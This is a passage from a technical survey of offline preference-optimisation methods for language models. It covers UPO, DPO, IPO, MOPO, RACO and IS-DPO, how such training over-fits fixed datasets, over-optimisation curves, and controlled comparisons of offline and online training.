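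A-LoL, an offline reinforcement learning method that Badrinath and colleagues used as a baseline, avoids this limitation, but its training can be unstable. It multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by the advantage itself, so a negative advantage pushes the probability down. It also multiplies by the ratio of the policy's to the reference's probability for the whole response, to correct for training on recorded data. That ratio is a product over tokens, so if the policy gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability just 1% higher than the reference does, the ratio is about 21,000. A-LoL has to clip the ratio, and runs still sometimes failed with exploding losses. UPO has no such ratio, and its largest gradient norm was about 20, compared with about 100,000 for DRO.

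### What the experiments measured

Badrinath and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and the original LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion. They used a mixture of Anthropic HH, OpenAssistant and SHP, three collections of preferences over open-ended dialogue. The auxiliary reward weighted safety, measured by a toxicity classifier, at 0.95 and readability at 0.05. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's responses to 512 prompts with the dataset's preferred responses on helpfulness, safety and conciseness. To evaluate safety, the team also took the riskiest tenth of the prompts and counted how often the classifier rated the model's response worse than the dataset's in each of six categories, such as threats and insults.

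The table gives averages over the five models. MODPO, UPO and the three methods labelled "with auxiliary reward" trained on both the preferences and the auxiliary reward. The auxiliary version of offline PPO adds $R$ to the method's fixed rewards for preferred and rejected responses.

| Method | GPT-4 win rate (%) | Safety violations (%) | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.4 | 36.2 | 7.60 |
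| KTO | 20.2 | 45.7 | 9.09 |
| DPO | 22.4 | 50.2 | 8.68 |
| Offline PPO | 31.7 | 36.6 | 8.14 |
| Offline PPO with auxiliary reward | 29.4 | 37.1 | 8.27 |
| DRO with auxiliary reward | 29.6 | 39.2 | 7.72 |
| A-LoL with auxiliary reward | 10.9 | 67.7 | 9.16 |
| MODPO | 22.1 | 46.8 | 8.71 |
| UPO | 32.3 | 28.2 | 7.46 |

UPO had the fewest safety violations, by a gap well outside the margin of error of about two points. Its win rate is harder to interpret. It leads offline PPO by only 0.6 points, with an error of 1.8 on each figure, and on LLaMA 13B offline PPO scored higher, at 47.3% to 44.4%. Much of UPO's lead over KTO comes from the Pythia models, where KTO won between 3% and 12% of comparisons and UPO between 19% and 28%. KTO made those models ramble. On the largest one, the median KTO response was more than five times as long as the preferred response in the dataset, while UPO's responses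 were about as long as the preferred one. On LLaMA, where KTO didn't cause rambling, UPO led KTO by 7.3 points on the 7B model and 2.6 points on the 13B model.

The settings suggest that imitation explains more of this than the auxiliary reward does. The combined reward ranges from 0 to 1, and the code multiplies the advantage by 0.5 before taking the exponential, so a fully toxic response keeps about 62% of the weight of a safe one at the same reading level. Moving from 9th-grade to 4th-grade language changes the combined reward by only 0.05 and the weight by 2.5%. Fewer than 5% of the recorded responses were unsafe. The term is thus close to plain supervised fine-tuning on the whole dataset, including rejected responses, which mostly undoes what KTO changed. UPO's reading level was 1.63 grades below KTO's, and 1.49 of those grades are a return to the starting model's level. Of the 17.5-point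 difference in safety, 9.5 points are a return to the starting model's level and 8 are an improvement on it. Running UPO with every weight set to 1 would show how much of that improvement depends on the reward.

There is some evidence that the reward affects the model's behaviour. On LLaMA 13B, Badrinath and colleagues varied the two weights, always summing to 1, and plotted safety against readability. UPO had a better curve than DRO and offline PPO with the auxiliary reward. For UPO, the readability weight correlated at 0.75 with the model's readability, and the safety weight at 0.48 with its safety. For DRO, the correlations were 0.00 and 0.11. With all the weight on readability, the average grade level was 6.98, compared with 7.30 in the main run and 7.55 for the starting model, though the error on each figure was between 0.3 and 0.4. All the safety results rely on the same classifier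 that supplied the training reward, so they cannot rule out over-optimisation, in which the policy learns to score well on the classifier without becoming safer.

UPO keeps its advantage when DPO replaces KTO as the preference loss. On LLaMA 13B, this version won 45.1% of GPT-4 comparisons, against 36.1% for DPO alone and 38.8% for MODPO. MODPO's results are weaker than those Zhou and colleagues reported, probably because the data differ. Their dataset, BeaverTails, has a safety label on every pair, while unsafe responses were rare in the UPO mixture.

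The auxiliary terms added at most 0.4% to the training time because KTO already computes the log-probabilities. Badrinath and colleagues did not run any online methods, because generating each batch of 32 responses took about 2.5 minutes on their eight GPUs, so 15,000 steps would have taken 26 days. They argue that the same money is better spent on training a larger model offline. That argument does not apply to a developer whose model size is fixed, and the results do not show how UPO would compare with online training.

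Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, tested online training with several rewards but did not compare it with UPO. In their method, the policy generates two responses to each prompt, a reward model for each objective scores them, and the response with the higher weighted total becomes the winner in an ordinary DPO loss. Because the label includes every objective, it cannot conflict with an auxiliary reward as it can in MODPO. In tests with Google's PaLM 2 models on dialogue and summarisation, the method gave better trade-offs than either reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt or averaging the parameters of specialist models trained with reinforcement learning. Its responses won by margins of 3% to 15%, according to a judge model. The labelling rule would also work on recorded pairs if a reward model can score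 both responses, but those responses would not come from the current policy.

### Choosing the weights

A developer has to choose how much user preference to give up for readability, because the training loss does not determine this trade-off. Badrinath and colleagues chose weights of 0.95 and 0.05 by intuition. Equal weights gave a higher GPT-4 score but worse safety. Even the effect of $\gamma$ was hard to predict. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 on LLaMA 13B reduced safety violations from 23.8% to 20.1%, although the difference is within the margin of error.

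The usual approach is to train models with several weightings and compare them. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model does better on one objective without doing worse on another. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that maximising a weighted sum of the objectives always gives a Pareto-optimal solution if all the weights are positive, but that each choice of weights needs its own training run and copy of the model. A single model that reads the weights as part of its input can replace all of these. Gupta and colleagues train one by writing the weights in front of the prompt, for example 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and drawing new weights for every training example. Drawing mostly extreme weights on the dialogue data produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but not a mixture of the two, while drawing mostly balanced weights on the summarisation data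 produced one that barely responded to the weights.

Maximizing a weighted average of rewards can also rule out a compromise that users may prefer. Suppose response A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.4 on both. Ignoring the KL penalty, no choice of weights ranks C first, because its weighted average is always 0.4 and either A or B always has at least 0.5. A policy that gives A and B half the time each also has a better average than C on both objectives. Yet a user who asks a medical question may well prefer always getting C to sometimes getting reckless advice and sometimes a refusal.

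Setting a minimum is often easier than setting a weight. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean in practice, and propose choosing one primary objective and a floor for each of the others. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a labeller prefers $y$ to a recorded response on the primary objective, and $q(y)$ the same probability on a secondary one. The method, MOPO, maximises the average of $p$ minus a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, subject to the average of $q$ being at least $b$. The solution has a familiar form:

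$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{p(y)+\lambda q(y)}{\tau}\Big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ has the same role as $\alpha$, but training sets its value. It rises while the policy falls short of the floor and drops when the policy exceeds it. In a toy problem with a known set of best trade-offs, MOPO came close to that set. DPO missed large parts of it, whether it was trained on labels for one objective, on pairs where both objectives agreed, or on labels from a weighted mixture.

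MOPO has to estimate from recorded data whether the new policy meets the floor, so it uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate of $q$. It then extracts the final policy by weighted imitation, so it also never assigns a negative weight to a response. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that MOPO matched or beat its baselines on real data but still lacks a rigorous theoretical analysis. For a property that software can measure, such as reading level, a developer can check the floor directly by generating and measuring new responses after training.

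### Training on objectives that conflict

Even with suitable weights, progress on one objective may undo progress on another. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to write good, short summaries. For the length objective, they labeled the shorter summary in each pair as the preferred one. People had preferred the longer summary in 60% of the 92,858 pairs, so the quality and length labels conflicted in those pairs.

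The simplest method gives each objective its own DPO loss and takes a weighted sum. On a pair with opposite labels and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the sum is lowest when the policy favours the summary ranked higher under the objective with weight 0.8, by a margin of $\log 4\approx1.39$. Changing that margin can't lower both losses, so any joint improvement has to come from the other 40% of pairs or from what the model learns across prompts.

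Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, looks for that joint progress at each step. Suppose a step of (1, 0) would improve the first objective fastest and a step of (−0.5, 0.5) the second. Weighting them 0.8 and 0.2 gives (0.7, 0.1), which makes the second objective worse. RACO considers steps within a set distance of this weighted step and picks the one that most helps whichever objective gains least. If that distance is 0.8 times the weighted step's length, RACO picks (0.3, 0.5), which improves both objectives. A clipping rule limits how much weight this correction can give an objective that the developer considers minor.

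On Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models, RACO gave better trade-offs between quality and length than adding the losses or using AMoPO, another offline method without a reward model. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, only RACO also made Llama's summaries more concise by the paper's measure. The safety results on BeaverTails were more mixed. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, a GPT-5.1 judge preferred RACO's responses in 53% to 77% of comparisons, across four models and both baselines. With less weight on helpfulness, RACO lost slightly more than half of the comparisons in several cases, partly because the judge put harmlessness first and RACO traded some of it for helpfulness.

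RACO's convergence theorem shows that any point where the method settles is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss, so the correction creates no new solutions. These gains must come from the path that training takes, which solution it reaches and where the developer stops.

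## How a model over-fits a fixed dataset

At some point in training on a fixed dataset, lowering the loss further stops improving the responses. Four things can go wrong, and fixing one may not fix the others. The margin between the two responses in a recorded pair can grow without limit. The preferred response can itself become less likely. Probability can move to responses that nobody rated. The policy can learn mistakes and biases in the labels as if they were signs of quality.

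### Margins without limit

When a dataset compares two responses only once, the preferred response $y_w$ has a 100% win rate over $y_l$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response wins with certainty only if its reward is infinitely higher. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) repeats Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' conclusion that the policy therefore over-fits whatever the strength of the KL penalty. The policy that minimises the DPO loss gives $y_l$ a probability of zero whether $\beta$ is 0.01 or 10, even if only 60% of labellers would have chosen $y_w$, because the dataset records only one labeller's choice.

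The coefficient $\beta$ affects how far the policy moves before the DPO loss flattens. The slope of the loss shrinks to 0.05 at a margin of 3, where the margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the log-ratios $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of $y_w$ and $y_l$. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 3 means training has multiplied the odds of $y_w$ over $y_l$ by $e^{30}$, or about $10^{13}$. With $\beta=0.01$, the factor is $e^{300}$.

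IPO stops widening the log-ratio gap at $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is its penalty strength (many papers call it $\beta$). A strength of 0.1 gives a gap of 5. If the two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the trained policy makes $y_w$ $e^5$, about 148, times as likely as the other response, and further training does not change that ratio. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a synthetic test with a few fixed options in which DPO over-fitted and IPO did not.

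Adding a target margin doesn't help if the target comes from the policy's own unbounded margins. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) used labels marking which of two preferences is stronger, and required the stronger pair's margin to exceed the weaker pair's. The loss fluctuated and could explode, so they had to cap the target at a fixed maximum and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

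### Preferred responses that become less likely

Suppose training brings the log-ratio of $y_w$ to −2 and that of $y_l$ to −7. The gap of 5 is IPO's target at a strength of 0.1, so the IPO loss on this pair is zero, even though $y_w$ now has only 14% of its original probability. Log-ratios of 1 and −4 also give zero loss, but they make $y_w$ 2.7 times as likely as before. Any loss that depends only on the gap is the same in both cases.

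It may seem odd that $y_w$ can fall at all, since a DPO step pushes $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ up. The explanation is that both responses depend on the same parameters. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step in the direction $g_w-g_l$ changes them by

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\propto\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\propto g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2$$

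The margin grows by $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, but $y_w$ loses probability whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. With $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$, the changes for $y_w$ and $y_l$ are −1 and −3. $y_w$ is likely to lose probability this way when the two responses are similar, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies that attribute the problem to similar pairs. It also lists studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct and lowering their probability is harmful.

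Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured how log-probabilities changed when they trained Pythia-410M, a small older model, on Anthropic HH for several epochs. Under DPO, the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.9 and that of rejected ones by 26.4, so the margin widened even though both became less likely. Unrelated responses fell by 27.6, while the output that was already most likely rose by 5.9. The next-token probabilities at each position must sum to 1, so lowering one token's probability raises others, and when that token is already rare, most of the freed probability goes to tokens that are already common. Under IPO, the log-probability of preferred responses still fell, but only by about 1.

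Once a preferred response starts to lose probability, it tends to keep losing it. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO for four epochs. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing probability in every later epoch.

Likelihood can fall without damage to the model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that developers often fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses first. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference, so their average log-ratio is close to $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which has to drop as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. In their experiments, quality first rose as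 this average fell and only later declined. A drop of one or two log units over a whole response may therefore be harmless, but a drop of 12 together with a collapse of unrelated text is hard to explain this way.

### Responses that nobody rated

The penalties in DPO and IPO act only on stored responses, so a policy can satisfy them while moving 90% of its probability to a third, unseen response, as in the earlier example. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an extreme case for IPO, where the reference assigns the third response zero probability. A policy can then minimise the IPO loss and still have an infinite KL divergence from the reference.

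This failure can happen even when the margin stays small. Rafailov and colleagues give an example in which two labellers disagree, one choosing $y_1$ and the other $y_2$, so the best margin is zero. A policy that gives each of these responses a probability of 0.5 minimises the DPO loss no better than a policy that puts all its probability on an unrated $y_3$. In a small simulated task with one recorded preference, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

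Pipano and colleagues connect this drift with the falling likelihood of preferred responses. They write down a second objective, whose penalty covers only the set $S_x$ of responses stored for the prompt:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\sum_{y\in S_x}\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second objective penalizes only the stored responses $S_x$, but putting its solution into the Bradley-Terry model gives the same DPO loss as the full KL penalty. DPO's derivation therefore cannot guarantee that the policy stays near the reference outside $S_x$. If an unstored response has at least as high a reward as every stored one, which is likely when only two are stored, the best policy under the second objective cuts each stored response to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability, because $\pi\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$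 is smallest at $\pi = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/e$. The theorem describes optimal solutions and doesn't show that gradient descent reaches them.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, look at the squared penalty on the log-ratio gap, which approximates the DPO and IPO penalties near the start of training. If the reference wrote both responses in each pair, the gradient of half the squared gap averages to

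$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]+2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta\big)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Descending along the second term lowers the probability of both stored responses, but the two terms cancel exactly if the probability of every stored response has fallen by the same factor. The penalty then neither causes nor resists a uniform loss, so they overstate its effect when they conclude that it drives probability out of the data. The lack of resistance is still a problem, because nothing corrects a uniform loss when another part of the update causes it.

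Drift can also affect prompts unrelated to the preference data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models on Anthropic HH with DPO and IPO, and both resulting models were markedly worse at common-sense completion and mathematics. A version with an explicit penalty for departing from the reference model kept its scores.

### Errors and biases in the labels

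The other failures could occur even with perfect labels, but real labels are also biased, and the best-known bias is towards length. Labellers often prefer the longer of two answers, and DPO amplifies this preference, so responses keep getting longer without getting better. Rafailov and colleagues regressed the implicit reward on response length and found that length explained far more of the reward in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model than in the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. Length also explained more when the policy had stayed close to the reference, so the bias appears early. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one that stays close to the reference, relies on the simplest feature that predicts the labels.

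Close calls are a second source of error, because labellers are least reliable when two responses are nearly equal. A model can therefore agree better with the labels yet write worse responses. Chittepu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing training comparisons for Llama-3.2-3B. Representing preferences of all strengths equally raised the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs by about 8 percentage points over the nearest baseline. Accuracy rose on weak preferences but fell on strong ones, and the model's responses were worse than with random sampling, which favoured strong preferences.

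### How soon quality peaks

Over-optimisation curves plot quality against distance from the reference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced them for online training, with a "gold" reward model in place of people and a second one, trained on its labels, as the target. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, their curve for reinforcement learning is

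$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

It rises to a peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then declines.

Offline losses have no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same hump. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$ each, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's summaries. A smaller $\beta$ led to more KL divergence, and beyond a point, further divergence lowered the win rate. In the runs with large KL budgets, quality peaked about 25% of the way through the first epoch. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest hardly deteriorated when trained with IPO. The formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support the hump more strongly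 than the exact equation.

Those models are now several generations old, but later studies of newer ones found similar results. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same task with $\beta=0.01$, and most of the offline methods they compared peaked after 30% to 40% of the data. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, also with $\beta=0.01$, and report that its summaries beat those of the starting model 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

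Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, extended the tests to safety data and to eight model families, the largest with 12 billion parameters. Models trained with DPO resisted harmful requests well but refused more harmless ones and wrote worse answers. On Llama-3.1, DPO's answer quality collapsed at $\beta=0.01$, and raising $\beta$ did not predictably keep the policy nearer the reference. Models trained with IPO kept their answer quality and refused few harmless requests, but their safety improved only slightly. None of these tests covered models as large as those leading laboratories now train. Larger Pythia models were less prone to over-optimisation, so the peak may come later in a very large model.

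### Remedies that keep the data fixed

Developers can limit the damage from over-fitting in several ways without generating new training responses. The table shows how much each can help, judging by its mechanism.

| Remedy | Runaway margin | Falling likelihood | Drift to unrated responses | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | limits it | limits it | limits it | does not remove length bias |
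| Importance sampling | partly | drops the affected pairs | slows it, cannot reverse it | no |
| Added likelihood term | no | yes | partly | no |
| Penalty on internal representations | no fixed limit | indirectly | indirectly | no |
| Clipped ratios | slows it | no | no | no |

Early stopping takes the least compute. Pipano and colleagues got a win rate 17 points higher by stopping after one epoch instead of four. But it is hard to know when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs predicted the win rate. Stopping after a fixed fraction of the data doesn't work either, because the peaks above range from a quarter of an epoch to a full one. A developer has to save checkpoints, generate responses from each and have people or a trusted model judge them, so evaluation is not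 offline even though training is.

### Reweighting the stored pairs

Nguyen and colleagues try to make the stored pairs count as if the current policy had written them. Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight:

$$w=\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\;\epsilon\right)$$

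The paper prints "max" instead of "min", but its text describes a cap. Without the cap, the average over reference responses equals the average over the policy's own, provided both policies can produce the same responses. The gradient of the squared penalty then points in the same direction as the gradient of the true KL divergence. The cap introduces some bias but keeps a few pairs with huge weights from dominating. It worked best at $e^1\approx2.7$.

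For the pair with log-ratios of −2 and −7, the weight is $e^{-9}$, or about 0.0001. IS-DPO therefore stops training on pairs whose responses have both become unlikely, a form of early stopping applied to each pair. With $\beta=0.01$, it settled at a KL divergence of about 30, and its win rate stayed level or kept improving while most other methods' win rates declined.

The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B. The first two columns are win rates against the preferred responses in Anthropic HH, as judged by a reward model and by GPT-4. MT-Bench scores answers in longer conversations on a scale of 1 to 10.

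| Method | HH, reward model (%) | HH, GPT-4 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 | 71.1 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| DPO with added likelihood term | 81.5 | 66.5 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9 | 58.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| χPO (a stronger divergence penalty) | 81.3 | 67.2 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 | 74.0 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

IS-DPO leads DPO on HH by about three points, whether the judge is the reward model or GPT-4. The judges disagree on the version with a length penalty, which the reward model scored above DPO and GPT-4 scored 13 points below it. This disagreement shows how hard it is to correct a bias in the labels when the judges may share it. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a length penalty and found that the policy still over-optimised.

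The importance-sampling formula has two limits. It assumes that the reference model wrote the stored responses, but other models wrote many of those in public datasets. Also, giving a pair a small weight nearly removes its effect on training, which stops the policy from being pushed further from the data but hardly brings it back. In the three-response example, the stored pair has a weight of only 0.008 when the policy puts 90% of its probability on the unrated response.

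### Holding up the preferred response

A more direct answer to falling likelihood is to add a term that raises it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

In the example with gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1), the extra term stops the probability of $y_w$ from falling once $\gamma$ exceeds the weight on the DPO step, $\beta\,\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the margin. With $\beta=0.1$, that weight is only 0.05 at the start of training. Like the supervised term in the original SLiC loss, the extra term also limits drift to unrated responses. But it does not limit the margin, and if a labeller chose the wrong response, it reinforces the mistake.

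The likelihood term is better supported by argument than by results. In the table above, adding it to DPO lowered the GPT-4 win rate on HH by 4.6 points and improved no other column. (The paper calls this version RPO, but it is not NVIDIA's method of that name.) With $\beta=0.01$, this version also over-optimised on summaries. Imitating the preferred responses keeps the policy near their quality, which is a disadvantage when the model could do better.

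Other methods reduce the push on the rejected response. Mouiche and Bahi multiply its log-ratio by a gate between 0 and 1. In one version the gate is $\sigma\big(50(s-0.1)\big)$, where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives the response's tokens. A rejected response with $s=0.2$ keeps 99% of its push, and one with $s=0.05$ keeps 8%. With the gate, preferred responses on Pythia-410M gained 1.2 log units instead of losing 11.9, and unrelated responses lost between 1.4 and 3.9 instead of 27.6. The margin was smaller, at 8.5 to 8.9 instead of 14.5. Cal-DPO, an earlier method that pulls implicit rewards towards fixed targets, did nearly as well, with a gain of 1.0 for preferred responses.

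Pipano and colleagues change the divergence. Their loss, SquaredPO, divides $\beta$ by each response's probability ratio, so a response at a log-ratio of −2 has a $\beta$ 7.4 times as large. The win rate against the starting model stayed between 50.6% and 51.0% over four epochs, and only 4.2% of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch kept falling. SquaredPO prevented the collapse but never did better than DPO did after one epoch.

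Cherednichenko and Klypa penalize each stored response separately for departing from the reference in either direction. If both responses lose probability, both penalties grow, whereas a penalty on only the gap between them may not. Their method, Suan, came close to DPO's resistance to harmful requests without DPO's loss of quality, and a larger penalty weight reliably kept the policy closer to the reference.

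### Penalising changes inside the model

All these penalties compare token probabilities, but two sentences with the same meaning can have very different tokens. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GANPO, which instead compares the models' internal representations, the vectors that the last layer computes as it processes a response. The method borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. At each step, the policy and the reference both process the stored pair. A separate network, called a discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's vectors from the reference's, and the policy receives a penalty that grows as the two become easier to tell apart. There is one discriminator for preferred responses and another for rejected ones. The penalty is added to an ordinary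 loss such as DPO or SimPO.

On AlpacaEval 2, GANPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Gemma2-2B from 27.8% to 29.7% with DPO and from 36.0% to 36.7% with SimPO. For Llama-3-8B, the win rate rose from 32.3% to 33.9% with DPO and from 48.3% to 50.5% with SimPO. Responses did not get longer. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so the sampling error on a single win rate is about 1.6 points. The gains are small by that measure, but all four are positive. A plain squared distance between the vectors did not help, which suggests that the learned comparison matters.

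GANPO uses only stored responses, so it does not measure how the policy behaves on other responses. It could still limit drift, because the same layers produce every response. The best evidence comes from sampling at a temperature of 1, where the model picks unlikely tokens more often than under greedy decoding. DPO's accuracy on strict instructions dropped by nearly 20% in that test, and GANPO's dropped less. Jiang and colleagues do not plot quality against KL divergence over a long run, so it is unclear whether GANPO delays the peak in quality. GANPO also preserves any faults in the reference model, because the reference defines what the vectors should look like.

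### Clipping repeated passes over the data

Going over the same records several times saves labelling but makes over-fitting worse. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, adapt PPO's clipping to this case. Their method, P²O, saves a snapshot $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ of the policy before each batch, takes three gradient steps on the batch and tracks the ratios $c_w=\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_w\mid x)$ and $c_l$, defined in the same way. The preference loss is

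$$-\log\sigma\big(\min(u,u_{\mathrm{clip}})\big),\qquad u=c_w\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-c_l\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

where $u_{\mathrm{clip}}$ is the same expression with both ratios confined to between 0.85 and 1.15. A KL penalty towards the reference completes the objective. PKTO, a variant, applies the same clipping to KTO.

Clipping is weaker in P²O than in PPO. PPO multiplies the clipped ratio by a fixed advantage, so the gradient vanishes once the ratio reaches its limit. P²O multiplies it by an implicit reward that depends on the policy, so some gradient remains, contrary to the paper's account. Inside the limits, the loss can also make a preferred response less likely. The derivative of $c_w\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)$ with respect to $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ is $c_w\beta$ times one plus the log-ratio. This is negative for a preferred response whose log-ratio has already fallen to −2, so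 the loss pushes its probability down further until the ratio reaches its lower limit. The paper's appendix treats the factor of one plus the log-ratio as close to 1, which is true only near the reference. PKTO's KL term doesn't prevent this decline, since it never penalises a preferred response for losing probability.

The experiments were small, with 400 training pairs, 100 test pairs and models of up to 1 billion parameters. On GPT-2 with Anthropic HH, the KL divergence per token after two epochs was 1.13 for DPO, 0.87 for P²O and 0.41 for PKTO. P²O and PKTO were usually a few points more accurate than DPO on held-out pairs, but with 100 pairs the standard error is about 5 points. On Orca, a set of reasoning preferences, the two larger models scored 0.77 and 0.80 with DPO, 0.63 and 0.73 with P²O, and 0.80 on both with PKTO. Liu and colleagues did not judge generated responses, and accuracy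 on pairs did not predict quality in the Pythia experiments.

Clipping made P²O more stable. Without it, the KL divergence rose to about 61. Even with clipping, P²O collapsed when it took five steps per batch instead of three. Plain DPO on the same model and data reached a KL divergence of only 1.13, so the ratios that P²O introduced cause much of the instability that clipping removes.

Because each batch starts from a new snapshot, clipping limits how fast the policy changes more than where it ends up. In the three-response example, suppose both stored responses lose 15% of their probability between one snapshot and the next. Every ratio is then 0.85, which the clip allows. After 15 snapshots the stored pair holds 9% of the probability and the unrated response 91%. Only the separate KL penalty could counter this shift, and only if the developer estimates it on responses that the policy now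 gives. Clipping also does not change the labels, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If labellers favoured long answers, a model trained with clipping still learns to write long answers, but more slowly. Someone has to sample the unrated response from the policy and score it to find out whether it is good.

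## Offline and online training compared in controlled experiments

Fresh responses should help catch the drift that a fixed dataset misses. Published results rarely show how much they help, because an online run usually differs from an offline one in other ways too. It may use a different loss, end up further from the reference model, cost several times as much and collect many more judgements.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

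A controlled comparison should start the online and offline runs from the same preference pairs. A program that learns a video game online gets the true score of every attempt, which gives it a clear advantage over one that only studies recordings. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that online preference training lacks this advantage, because its reward model learns from the same pairs that the offline loss uses. If the quality of that reward model is the bottleneck, online training might not perform better.

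A controlled comparison of offline and online training should also use the same loss for both. Comparing PPO with DPO changes both the loss and the source of the responses. Pairwise losses such as DPO avoid this problem because they can be used in both settings. Lanchantin and colleagues note that DPO does not depend on how the samples were generated.

Comparisons of offline and online training can mislead if they ignore distance from the reference policy, because quality first rises and then falls as the trained policy moves away from it. *REBEL* (2024) trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human summaries. At 2.8 billion parameters, DPO won 53.7% of comparisons when trained offline on recorded pairs and 63.1% when trained online on fresh ones. But the offline policy had a KL divergence of 64 from the reference and the online policy only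 28, so over-optimisation may account for part of the gap. At 1.4 billion parameters, both divergences were close to 30, and the online version still led by 47.2% to 42.7%.

Compute is harder to equalise. An online run has to generate and score every response, and someone has to train the reward model first.

The remaining difference is access to the true judge. If the judge scores every new response during training, the online run receives far more information than a fixed set of labels contains. In an experiment, a large model can replace human judges, as in Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation curves, and the experimenter decides how many of its scores each method receives.

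### One loss with recorded and fresh responses

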